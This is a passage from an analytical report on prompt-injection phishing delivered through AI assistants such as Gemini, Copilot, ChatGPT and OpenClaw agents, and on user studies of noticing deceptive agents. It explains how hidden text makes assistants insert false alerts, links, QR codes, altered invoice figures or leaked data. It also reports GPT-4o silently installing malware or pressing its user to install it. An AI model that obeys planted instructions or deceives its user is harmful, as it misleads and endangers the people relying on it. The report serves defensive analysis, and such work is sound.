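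The later accounts from journalists, an intergovernmental organisation and a leading AI laboratory add no new tests or victims. Together they provide no more evidence than CloudSEK's original page, though they may look like independent confirmation. Evidence that attackers have reached real users through an AI assistant has to come from other cases.

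## Which other assistants have relayed an attacker's message, and is it happening outside tests?

Since July 2025, researchers have got Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT to deliver an attacker's message inside an otherwise ordinary summary. Security companies have also found emails and web pages in circulation that carry instructions apparently meant for such tools. None of their reports shows that a criminal's hidden text reached a real user through an assistant and that the user then acted on it.

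### Gemini's false password warning

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0din, a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI systems. The attacker sends an email with no links or attachments but with an instruction hidden in its code as white text of zero size. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini adds a warning that her Gmail password has leaked and gives her a phone number to call.

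This lure is more believable in its setting than CloudSEK's was. Google runs both Gemini and Gmail, so a user could believe that Google would warn her there about her password, whereas a reader wouldn't expect a biomedical article to end in a Windows command. Giving a phone number also means the attacker doesn't need a link, which a mail filter could have checked, and the rest of the fraud takes place on a phone call that no software on her computer can inspect.

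Figueroa attributes the attack's success partly to a label that made the instruction look like an administrator's, and he claims that Gemini gives such text higher priority. This is plausible but still a guess, because he reports no trial without the label. He also gives no success rate. 0din rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim would still have to respond.

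According to Figueroa, Google had already published mitigations after similar reports in 2024, yet the technique still worked. A retest on 15 July, five days after Figueroa's post, succeeded again, though the summary also flagged a hidden warning. It is unclear whether or when Google blocked the technique. IT Brew (2025) reported that Google had seen no active attacks of this kind.

### One brand of assistant, three different results

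The security vendor Permiso tried a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and found that the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, compares three places:

- The Summarize button in Outlook refused to process an email with an obvious injection. With longer and more natural emails, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let fragments of the planted text through.
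- The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was more cautious and mostly ignored the injection or refused to follow it, but it complied in some email programs.
- Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most cooperative. It wrote a normal summary and added the attacker's text at the end.

Permiso gives no counts, so the ranking is only rough, but it shows how much safeguards can vary within a single product. An employee who has seen Copilot refuse a suspicious email in Outlook may conclude that Copilot catches such emails, and then trust its summary of the same email in Teams.

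Permiso used the weakness to add an "Action Required" section, which told the user of a sign-in from an unknown device and offered a link to secure the account. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, quotes Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with the discovery, who was most interested in how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant. This was his own impression, and he knew the alert was false. Permiso did not report comparing ordinary users' reactions to the email and the summary.

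In a more serious variant, the email told Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages. Copilot put material from them into the attacker's link, and clicking it would have sent the material to the attacker's server. Unlike the false alert alone, this output contains confidential data that a filter could in principle recognise. Permiso cautions that actual theft would depend on the user's permissions, how the program handles links and the company's other controls.

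Microsoft's response is the best documented of the three vendors'. Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft found that the way certain versions of its software displayed and handled links contributed to the problem, and it finished rolling out a fix on 11 March, 47 days after the report. Permiso published its findings the next day, but its timeline doesn't include what the fix changed. If Microsoft changed only how its software handles links, an attacker's email might still be able to make Copilot recommend a phone number.

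The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), classes it as an "information disclosure" vulnerability. It includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no exploitation as of 16 March. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) repeats Microsoft's severity rating of 7.1 out of 10 and its assessment that there was no known exploitation and a low likelihood of it. These entries are reasonable evidence that Microsoft had seen no attacks by mid-March, but weaker evidence that none occurred, because a victim who followed a false alert might never learn that an injection had put it in the summary.

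Microsoft classified the flaw as one that could disclose data, and its severity score reflects a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity (whether information can be trusted). A version that deceived users without leaking anything would presumably have scored lower, even if it harmed them more.

### ChatGPhish

Permiso then moved from emails to web pages. Its *ChatGPhish* describes an attack in which the user opens a page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The test page was a GitHub project description with an instruction to the model added at the end. ChatGPT summarised the project accurately, then told the user that someone had added a new device to her account and gave her a link to click. An ordinary page on Permiso's own server produced the same behaviour, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. Permiso says it was not specific to Firefox either, because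 the browser only passed the page to ChatGPT.

The attack exploits the way ChatGPT displays its answers. The model writes in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and the ChatGPT website converts it into headings, links and pictures. If the attacker's page contains the notation for a link and the model copies it, the website shows a working link in the answer, without labeling it as coming from the page.

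The same method can display a picture, and Permiso used it to put a QR code in the answer. A user who scans the code with her phone is no longer covered by the protections on her work computer. She also can't see the address until she scans the code, whereas she could check a link by hovering over it.

A picture can also help the attacker without deceiving anyone. The user only has to ask for the summary, and her browser automatically fetches the picture from the attacker's server, which records her network address, her browser type and the time. This information has little direct value to the attacker, but it could confirm that a particular target had read the page and help with a later approach.

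Press accounts of the case report that OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible" and then "Duplicate". Permiso's timeline bears this out but adds a step, and the labels apply to two separate submissions:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Permiso submits its first report through Bugcrowd, a company that runs disclosure programmes |
| 30 April | OpenAI marks it "Not Reproducible", citing too little detail |
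| 1 May | Permiso submits a revised report with fuller steps and screenshots |
| 1 May and later | The revised report receives the label "Not Applicable", and later becomes a duplicate of an earlier report |
| 7 May | Permiso asks for further discussion of the wider impact |
| 29 May | Permiso publishes |

The first label meant that OpenAI could not repeat the attack from the details it had, so it is weak evidence about whether the attack worked. "Duplicate" is more informative because it implies that someone else had already reported the problem to OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI considered the problem serious or intended to fix it. The timeline also comes only from Permiso, and OpenAI may have had reasons that Permiso leaves out.

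CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. If so, The Register worked from a fuller description of the attack than OpenAI first received. PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* says nobody had confirmed a fix at the time of disclosure, and Permiso's timeline mentions no fix.

The contrast with Microsoft may be partly due to what was reported. Permiso showed Microsoft an assistant that could put internal messages into an attacker's link, which is a familiar kind of security flaw. It showed OpenAI an assistant that could mislead its user and leak a network address. Disclosure programmes developed around software flaws, and a false statement in an answer may not fit their categories, however much damage it could do.

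### A false invoice and a made-to-order shop

An attacker can also corrupt a summary without adding an alert or a link. In August 2026, Forcepoint tested whether hidden text could replace the facts in a summary. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the test. He built an Outlook add-in that sent emails to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and gave the model two nearly identical emails about an invoice. One contained 472 hidden characters alongside 537 visible ones. The hidden passage supplied a false amount and date, and told the model not to mention the passage.

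All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and the false amount, €46,200, more than five times the real one. All ten also left out the real deadline and the name of a person in the visible text. None contained any hint of a contradiction. The ten summaries of the clean email contained none of the false details. Gibney set the criteria for success before he ran the test, so he could not choose a flattering measure afterwards.

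Gibney's attack succeeded in all ten runs, but he used the same email each time and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Ten runs at that setting are nearly equivalent to one, so they show that the result is stable for that email but provide little evidence of how other emails would fare. He also left out every recommended safeguard and calls his design "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built". The test shows that an unprotected summariser can replace true figures with false ones and leave no trace in the summary. He attacked no commercial product, so the test does not provide a success rate for Copilot or Gemini.

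Unlike the Gemini attack, this kind of deception leaves the true amount in the visible email, so an employee who opens it before paying will find a different number. ReversingLabs quotes Gibney as saying that a summariser with permission to send emails or approve requests would be a much more serious target, though an employee who trusts the summary could approve the payment herself.

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes a demonstration in which the assistant itself created the phishing page. The researchers planted instructions in a shared document or email. When the user asked for help with an Amazon purchase, the assistant answered with a page that imitated an Amazon checkout, with fields for her password and credit card. The attacker chose the fields beforehand but did not have to know what she would ask for, because the assistant matched the page to her request. She still had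 to click a link that downloaded the page as a file, then open the file and fill it in. She could stop at any of these steps, and a scanner could examine the file.

### Emails and pages in circulation

On 7 October 2026 the email security vendor Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails aimed at both a human reader and an AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the sample looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It had the same sender and recipient address and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. For the human reader, it carried a password-protected attachment, which filters cannot easily inspect, and gave the password in the text. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or the theft of login details.

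The email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, her assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary and send her back to it. The injection supports a conventional attack, so the fraud does not depend on it entirely. Adding the hidden text takes little effort, and a criminal loses nothing if the assistant ignores it, unless the text alerts a filter.

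Barracuda also described an invoice email that is closer to the case of the employee and her summary. The email contained a hidden instruction for the summariser to add a false priority action, changing a vendor's payment details. An employee who followed it would send the next payment to the attacker without opening an attachment or running a command.

These emails are good evidence that someone is trying the method, but they don't show how well it works. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Infosecurity Magazine lists the invoice among several "real-world examples", along with a CV containing an instruction for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10, but it gives no date, number of recipients or victim for any of them. It also does not report that an assistant repeated the false payment instruction.

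Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had made a similar claim over a year earlier, in the same month as the Gemini demonstration. It reported attacks that placed malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. This need not conflict with Google's statement that it had seen no active attacks, because Google was referring to one technique against one product.

Forcepoint has made the most direct claim that criminals are combining ClickFix with hidden text for summarisers. Kumar writes that the company's monitoring found short-lived ClickFix sites, many online for less than a day, with white-on-white text and invisible characters that language models could read. He interprets the short bursts of activity over 90 days as attackers testing how summarisers respond.

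Kumar's main example, a page that impersonated Booking.com, does not support the claim well. The page showed a fake CAPTCHA and led visitors through steps that delivered a program for stealing login details. This is an ordinary ClickFix page, which works without a summariser. Kumar shows the CAPTCHA, the steps and the malicious code, but not the hidden text. It's also hard to see why anyone would ask for a summary of a CAPTCHA. Hidden text on such a page is more likely meant for automated security scanners, which Kumar mentions as a possible target.

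Kumar also says that APT28 and Lazarus, hacking groups that Western governments link to Russia and North Korea, are testing these methods, but he offers no evidence that a reader could check. He concedes that in every attack Forcepoint had observed, people still had to click, paste or open something themselves. He does not show a commercial assistant passing on a criminal's command.

### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

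The clearest evidence of planted prompts in circulation concerns businesses, not criminals. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one of these buttons opens the visitor's assistant with the prompt already written. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction meant to make the assistant favour the company in later recommendations, for instance by remembering it as a trusted source.

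The visitor would probably notice nothing, because she gets the summary she wanted. The effect comes later, when she asks a different question and the assistant recommends the company without mentioning the button. By then she is unlikely to connect the recommendation to the button. In Franklin and colleagues' classification, this attack targets the agent's memory, but it harms the person who takes the advice.

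The route also bypasses models' training to prioritize users over web pages, because clicking the button submits the prompt as the visitor's own request. A criminal could use a similar button to request a summary that ends with a false fix, though Microsoft's finding was about recommendations.

Microsoft counted prompts, so its figure doesn't show how many answers were biased. An assistant without memory could not carry the preference into a later conversation, and one with memory might refuse to store it. Even where the prompt worked, harm would be hard to prove, because someone would have to show that the user bought a worse product than she otherwise would have.

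### Hidden text that is meant for filters

Much of the hidden text in current phishing emails is meant to get past spam filters, so it is not evidence of attacks through summaries. In this method, called text salting, a spammer adds harmless words that the recipient cannot see, to lower the suspicion score that a filter gives the whole message. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports text salting in more than a million phishing emails about expiring rewards and gift cards. The hidden text included stories and project notes full of words such as "puppy" and "training", but no instructions.

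Some spammers now aim such text at AI filters, which makes the distinction easier to miss. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails that the security company Sublime found in 2026, one of which contained an entire romance novel in tiny type. The spammers apparently hoped that a language model would judge the email harmless because most of its text was. Luke Wescott of Sublime had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but said of the tactic, "We did not see it work".

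In a September article, Microsoft (2026) describes ASCII smuggling, which uses a largely abandoned set of characters that appear blank on most screens but remain readable to software. Researchers made the technique well known as a way to hide instructions from people while showing them to a language model. The live campaign that Microsoft found used the characters to get past email filters, not to instruct assistants.

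A security team that finds hidden text in an email therefore needs to read it before deciding what kind of attack it has found. The sender may be trying to deceive the user through her assistant, as with an instruction to add an urgent payment to the summary, or trying to get the email into her inbox, as with a chapter about puppies.

### Grading the cases

The lack of confirmed victims is only moderately reassuring. An employee who has changed a vendor's bank details may not remember that the advice came from a summary, and the assistant may not have kept a copy. If investigators open the email, they will see harmless text unless they examine its code. But Barracuda, Forcepoint and their competitors sell protection against these attacks and would have good reason to publicise a victim. Their silence suggests, but doesn't prove, that successful attacks of this kind are still uncommon or small.

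The table grades the material by what its sources report. It leaves out text salting, and also campaigns that use shared AI chats, which do not depend on an assistant obeying hidden text. "Not shown" means the source reports no evidence either way.

| Case | Found in circulation? | Did an assistant relay it? | Did a person act on the output? | Confirmed harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK's ransomware page (2025) | No | Yes, in tests | No | No |
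| Gemini's false password warning (2025) | No | Yes, in tests | No | No |
| Copilot's false security alert (2026) | No | Yes, in tests before the fix | No | No |
| ChatGPhish (2026) | No | Yes, in tests | No | No |
| False invoice amount (2026) | No | Yes, on an unprotected tool built for the test | No | No |
| Imitation Amazon checkout | No | Yes, in a demonstration | Only as part of the demonstration | No |
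| ClickFix pages with hidden text | Yes, according to Forcepoint | Only in Forcepoint's simulations | Not shown | Not shown |
| Phishing email with a locked attachment (2026) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Invoice email with a false payment change (2026) | Apparently, but with no details | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons (2026) | Yes, over 50 prompts | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

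## Have people run malicious commands because an AI chat gave them?

Yes, people have done this in at least two confirmed cases. The security company Huntress has traced two infections to commands that people copied from chats on genuine AI sites, and two more to custom versions of ChatGPT that sent people elsewhere for the command. In these attacks, the attacker prepares the chat or assistant in advance and uses search results or advertisements to bring people to it. The attacks don't involve a summariser or hidden text.

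ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all let users publish a conversation as a web page. The page has the AI company's address and design, but a stranger may have written all of its important content.

### From a search to an infected Mac

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* begins with an alert on 5 December 2025 about AMOS, an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets) for Apple computers. The investigators expected to find a phishing email or a fake installer. Instead, they found this sequence:

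1. The victim searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS".
2. Near the top of the results, Google showed links to a ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation on the subject.
3. The victim opened the ChatGPT conversation, which gave numbered steps and reassurances that the clean-up was safe.
4. The victim pasted a command from it into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, and ran it.
5. The command fetched a script that asked for the "System Password", checked the answer in the background and used it to take full control of the computer.
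6. The script installed AMOS, which restarts itself within a second if anyone stops it.

The Mac gave no warning because Gatekeeper, its built-in check on new software, does not inspect pasted commands. The victim could still have stopped at the password request, which lacked Apple's usual branding.

Huntress said the incident "is not ClickFix" but later called the instructions "ClickFix-like". Unlike the usual ClickFix target, this victim already had a problem to solve, so the attacker only had to supply the fix.

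Huntress attributes the links' prominence to search poisoning, the manipulation of search rankings. But The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) reports repeating the search and finding the ChatGPT link at the top of the sponsored results. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* also describes a sponsored link, which stayed up for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings. Advertising fits Huntress' observation that both links appeared above the ordinary results. It would also make the attack easier to repeat, since anyone with an advertising account can buy a place at the top.

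Huntress says the attacker created a ChatGPT conversation that ended in a malicious fix and then shared it. Huntress doesn't give the attacker's prompts, so it's unclear whether the attacker deceived ChatGPT, as Engadget's headline suggests, or just asked it to repeat text. The victim read the shared conversation and never asked ChatGPT anything.

### Shared Claude chats

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes six waves of Google ads between 8 April and 14 June 2026, aimed mainly at people looking for AI programming tools. In the first four waves, the ads led to fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free hosting service. On 6 May the attackers began using shared chats on claude.ai. Some of these posed as guides from "Apple Support" and told the visitor to paste a command into Terminal. The command installed an infostealer called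 MacSync, unless the computer had a Russian keyboard layout.

Trend Micro's figure of more than 2,000 victims counts visits, not infections. Its figures for the six waves add up to 2,530 "traffic hits", and the 772 hits from Taiwan are 30.5 per cent of that total, the same share of victims that it places there. Only 626 hits, about a quarter, were on shared Claude chats. Trend Micro also says the campaign lasted seven weeks, although its dates span nearly ten. Of the 106 malicious hostnames it counted, 92 were on GitLab Pages, so the total is not a count of Claude chats.

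The targeted programmers should know the danger of running an unfamiliar command, but Trend Micro argues that they are more likely to run one without suspicion. This is plausible because programmers often install legitimate software by pasting a command from its website. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* describes a similar campaign, in which the attackers bought advertisements for searches such as "brew install". Mac users normally install Homebrew, the tool these people wanted, with a pasted command. The malicious pages had about 25,000 views in total, but AdGuard says it cannot know how many led to someone running the command.

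Trend Micro recorded about 68 hits a day in the first four waves and about 19 a day in the last two, after the attackers had moved from GitLab to claude.ai. These figures don't show whether an AI company's address makes a lure more or less effective, because the number of hits depends on how many advertisements the attackers bought and how quickly Google removed them. Trend Micro also did not measure what visitors did on either site. The attackers may have moved because claude.ai is harder to block. A company can easily block a suspicious GitLab address, but blocking claude.ai would cut off employees who use Claude for work.

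Researchers also have trouble seeing the ads that victims see. Trend Micro could not directly reproduce the sponsored results. Push Security had the same difficulty with a related campaign and suggests that attackers show such ads only in certain places or at certain times. In four of five cases in Push Security's data, people reached ClickFix pages through search rather than email, so a company that monitors only its email would miss most of them.

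At least one person has run a malicious command from a shared Claude chat. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a Mac user who searched Google for Claude, clicked a sponsored result and pasted a command from an "Apple Support" guide on claude.ai. The MacSync malware then stole passwords, browser cookies and the keys to cloud accounts. The lure and the malware match those in Trend Micro's report, so this was probably the same campaign.

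Huntress also describes a larger attack from July 2026, which hit more than 29 organisations. It used a Claude artifact, a small web page that Claude generates and a user can publish. The artifact imitated the download page for Claude's desktop program and sent visitors to another site for the malware. These victims downloaded a program rather than pasting a command, so their case is evidence that people trust a page on claude.ai, but not that they follow advice in a chat.

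### A custom GPT with only one answer

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and can share. According to Cybernews' *850+ fake ChatGPT ads on Google trick Windows users into installing malware*, researchers at the company Island found attackers advertising custom GPTs to people who searched for ChatGPT. Whatever the visitor typed, the GPT replied that the service had too much traffic and recommended a "backup domain", which led to a fake verification page. There, the visitor had to run a command to prove they were human. The command installed software that let the attacker control the computer remotely.

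The attackers didn't need prompt injection. Whoever builds a custom GPT writes its instructions, and ChatGPT is supposed to follow them.

The number in the Cybernews headline is a count of arrivals through advertisements, not of the advertisements themselves. Island recorded about 850 of these "paid-ad landings" over three months ending in August 2026. They came from 71 advertising campaigns and involved 26 imitation ChatGPT destinations. Island's data does not show how many people ran the command, and ConsumerAffairs' *Fake ChatGPT scam uses trusted websites to trick users into installing malware* repeats the company's caution that the landings are not infections.

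SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack* reports that Huntress counted at least 40 victims of what appears to be the same or a related operation, and confirmed that two of the intrusions began with a custom GPT. One of the GPTs was named "Plus 5.6", which made it look like an official version of ChatGPT. According to ConsumerAffairs, all 40 incidents involved the fake verification site, so the other 38 victims may have reached it by another route. OpenAI had removed the GPT by 25 September, but Huntress found another GPT two days later.

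Even the two confirmed cases only partly involve trust in an AI's advice. ChatGPT's answer contained a link, and the command came from a page that imitated Cloudflare, a company whose security checks appear on many websites. The victims trusted the chat enough to follow the link, then fell for an ordinary ClickFix page.

### Add-ons that require a "prerequisite"

In the cases so far, victims read the attacker's words on a web page. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, can pass such words on to its users itself. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, add-ons that consist largely of written instructions for the agent. Trend Micro found 39 skills with instructions to install a fake program called "OpenClawCLI" before use. The installation page supplied a command that installed AMOS.

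The skill file contained no malware, only a request to install something and a link. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, rated it benign. The agent read the file, visited the page and fetched the installation instructions. What it did next depended on the language model:

- Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped.
- GPT-4o sometimes installed the program without telling the user, and sometimes kept prompting the user to install it.

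Trend Micro does not say how many trials it ran, so this comparison gives no refusal rate for either model. Both models are now out of date, and because GPT-4o is about a year and a half older than Opus 4.5, the difference between them may reflect general progress more than the choice of developer.

GPT-4o's silent installation was an ordinary hijacking, while its prompts to the user were agent-mediated deception, in which a compromised agent deceives the person it works for. Repeated prompts could also cause approval fatigue. An attacker would presumably prefer the silent installation, because a user might refuse a prompt.

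The attacker still needed the user to enter the Mac's password. Once running, the malware asked for it in a fake dialog, then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users may already have granted that permission. These requests came from the malware, not the agent, so a user who entered the password was not necessarily following the agent's advice.

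Other security companies found the same kind of lure. 1Password's *From magic to malware* describes a skill that began with a "required dependency" called "openclaw-core" and linked to a page designed to make the agent run a command. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, lists fake prerequisites among the techniques used in early OpenClaw campaigns. It also cites Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills, and Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks. The 39 skills overlap heavily with Koi's 341, so adding the two counts would count many skills twice.

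These are counts of add-ons, not of people who installed them, and Trend Micro does not identify a victim. But it does show that criminals published the lure on a public marketplace and that a real agent passed it on when researchers tried it. For the phishing emails that Barracuda found, nobody showed that an assistant had repeated the planted instruction. The only step not shown in Trend Micro's work is a user outside a test installing the program because the agent said to.

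### What the infections show about trust in AI

To estimate how often people run a command they see on an AI site, researchers would need to know how many people saw it and how many of them ran it. The reports usually give only one of these numbers.

| Lure | Recorded exposure | Confirmed infections |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Grok chats about disk space (2025) | Not reported | One |
| Shared Claude chats found by Trend Micro (2026) | 626 hits | None reported |
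| Claude pages found by AdGuard | About 25,000 views | None reported |
| Claude chat posing as Apple Support, found by Huntress | Not reported | One |
| Custom GPTs (2026) | About 850 landings, counted by Island | Two, confirmed by Huntress |
| Claude artifact with a false download (2026) | 7,100 page views | More than 29 organisations |

The artifact is the only lure with a view count and a count of affected organisations for the same page. Securonix's *FakeAgent* reports 7,100 views, and the 29 organisations Huntress counted equal about 0.4 per cent of that figure. This would be a poor estimate of the share of visitors who fell for the page. Huntress counted only organisations it could see, and one organisation may have several victims. Some of the views may have come from repeat visits, automated scanners or researchers.

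Even a rough estimate of how many computers the other lures infected is impossible. If one in a thousand of AdGuard's 25,000 views led someone to run the command, 25 computers would have been infected, and if one in a hundred did, 250 would have been. The available figures are consistent with either rate.

It is also unclear how much the AI's name contributed. Huntress argues that the ChatGPT lure exploited people's trust in the search engine, the platform, the familiar format and the plausible content, as well as their habit of copying commands from the internet. Because all of these were present at once, it is impossible to tell from this case which of them persuaded the victim. Huntress says the victim believed the advice came from a trusted AI assistant, but it reports no interview in which the victim said so. In the Claude chats, the attackers used Apple's name as well as Claude's, so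 a visitor may have trusted the guide because they thought Apple had written it.

Criminals can also succeed without a page on a genuine AI site. *Fake AI, real malware*, a review by the security company Sophos of its casework from July 2025 to June 2026, includes a fake Claude site that delivered a previously undocumented backdoor. AMOS spread through pirated Mac software before its operators turned to AI chats. To isolate the effect of the AI's name, researchers would have to show similar people the same instructions on an AI site and on an ordinary help page.

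As with the Lampion campaign, the results may not apply to the employee and her summary, because the Mac user was already looking for a fix and read a stranger's chat instead of an answer from an assistant.

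## How often do people notice, and can human review catch it?

People rarely notice when an agent deceives them. In the largest study, participants who had seen only a general warning reported something unusual in 8.6 per cent of the tasks in which a compromised agent deceived them. Human review can catch more, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's own account has little evidence to judge it by. None of the studies below measures how often people run a malicious command because a summariser recommended it, so any estimate for the employee and her summary has to rely on studies of related problems.

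### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, according to the review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The employee makes the first kind if she runs the command in her summary, and a colleague who misses a payment deadline that the summary left out makes the second.

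Researchers studied over-reliance on machines in aviation, medicine and the armed forces long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance by how people allocate their attention. On this account, people attend less to work that a machine seems to be doing well, so a busy expert may be as vulnerable as a novice.

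The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An employee can run a suggested command in seconds, but checking it could take her half an hour.

In some experiments, people seldom follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task to 1,592 members of the US public and to cadets at West Point, the military academy. The public switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, and both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement of a tissue sample for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560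 assessments, about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong was higher.

These low rates may not carry over to summaries. Participants in both experiments made their own judgement before they saw the advice, a step that *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The employee asked for a summary to avoid reading the page, so she has no earlier judgement to weigh against it.

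People may also be reluctant to admit they have no view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to an AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the AI's advice was usually wrong. Participants gave more wrong answers and felt more confident about them. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less and did better, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI access.

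### Approval fatigue

Automation bias can affect how a person judges even the first summary they read, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many requests. Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies that found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown during software installation, and that people accepted consent dialogs because the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate.

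Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit with agents. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when a deadline was close. The paper warns tool makers not to read repeated approval as growing trust, since it may only show that people want to get on with work.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage by agents to people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. People write such reports after something goes wrong, so these numbers don't measure the risk of an average session.

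Fatigue matters less in the employee's case, because her summariser gives her one piece of advice and doesn't ask her to approve anything. It matters more when an agent asks someone for permission dozens of times a day.

### From "is this safe?" to "is this done?"

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that delegation changes what people look for. Someone who receives an unexpected email acts as a gatekeeper and asks whether it is safe, while someone who has given an agent a job acts as a manager and asks whether the job is done. When the employee receives the summary, she checks whether it answers her question, and a summary containing a malicious command may answer it very well.

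The argument fits what psychologists know about attention, but the study does not test it, because no comparison group received the same false advice in an ordinary email. The study therefore can't show whether people catch a deceptive agent less often than they catch phishing.

### The HAT-Lab study

Li and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab, short for Human-Agent Trust Laboratory, in which people do realistic work with an agent that the researchers have compromised. They recruited participants online, paid them €9 an hour and kept 303 of the original 329 after removing those who rushed, used the wrong agent or gave poor answers. Each session lasted about 40 minutes. The researchers did not mention that the study was about security, and each participant did three of these nine tasks:

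| Participant's task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Produce cover letters | Gave one word an odd foreign spelling |
| Choose the best candidate from CVs | Inflated one candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report from a depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high risk score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Misjudged its quality |
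| Answer a question with cited sources | Switched off its own web search and invented citations |
| Get advice on adding a software library | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Sent personal data to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Choose a means of transport | Added $10 to a competitor's price |

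Every participant also received one of three warnings. The weakest was a static notice at the start of the session. The next was a small icon and caution beside each of the agent's answers. When the agent produced suspicious output, the strongest warning interrupted the participant with an alert they had to acknowledge.

Afterwards, the researchers asked each participant whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk, but counted an attack as correctly identified only if the participant could also describe how it worked.

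| Warning | People, according to the text | People, according to the results table | Risk perceived | Attacks perceived, if each person did three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 101 | 183 | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Persistent reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

Participants correctly identified the attack in 2.7 per cent of cases with the static notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert. The claim in the paper's introduction and conclusion that "only 2.7%" of users correctly identify these attacks applies only to the static notice, which was the weakest warning. These rates are per attack. The rate per person was higher, with 85 of the 303 participants (28 per cent) noticing at least one attack.

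### Do the numbers hold up?

The two sets of group sizes cannot both be right. The set with the larger static-notice group fits the results better, because every percentage in the table, including the separate figures for professionals and general users, then matches a whole number of attacks. With groups of 103 and 99 people doing three tasks each, no whole number of attacks gives 20.0 or 25.0 per cent.

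Li and colleagues say they assigned the warnings at random and got balanced groups, but random assignment with equal chances would almost never put 183 people in one group and 60 in each of the others. If the researchers recruited some groups later or differently, the groups may have differed in more than their warnings.

If the groups were otherwise comparable, the stronger warnings helped, because the difference between 8.6 per cent and 20.0 per cent is too large to plausibly be chance. The reminder and the alert differed by only nine attacks out of 180, which could easily be chance, so the study provides little evidence that interrupting people makes them notice more than a constant reminder does.

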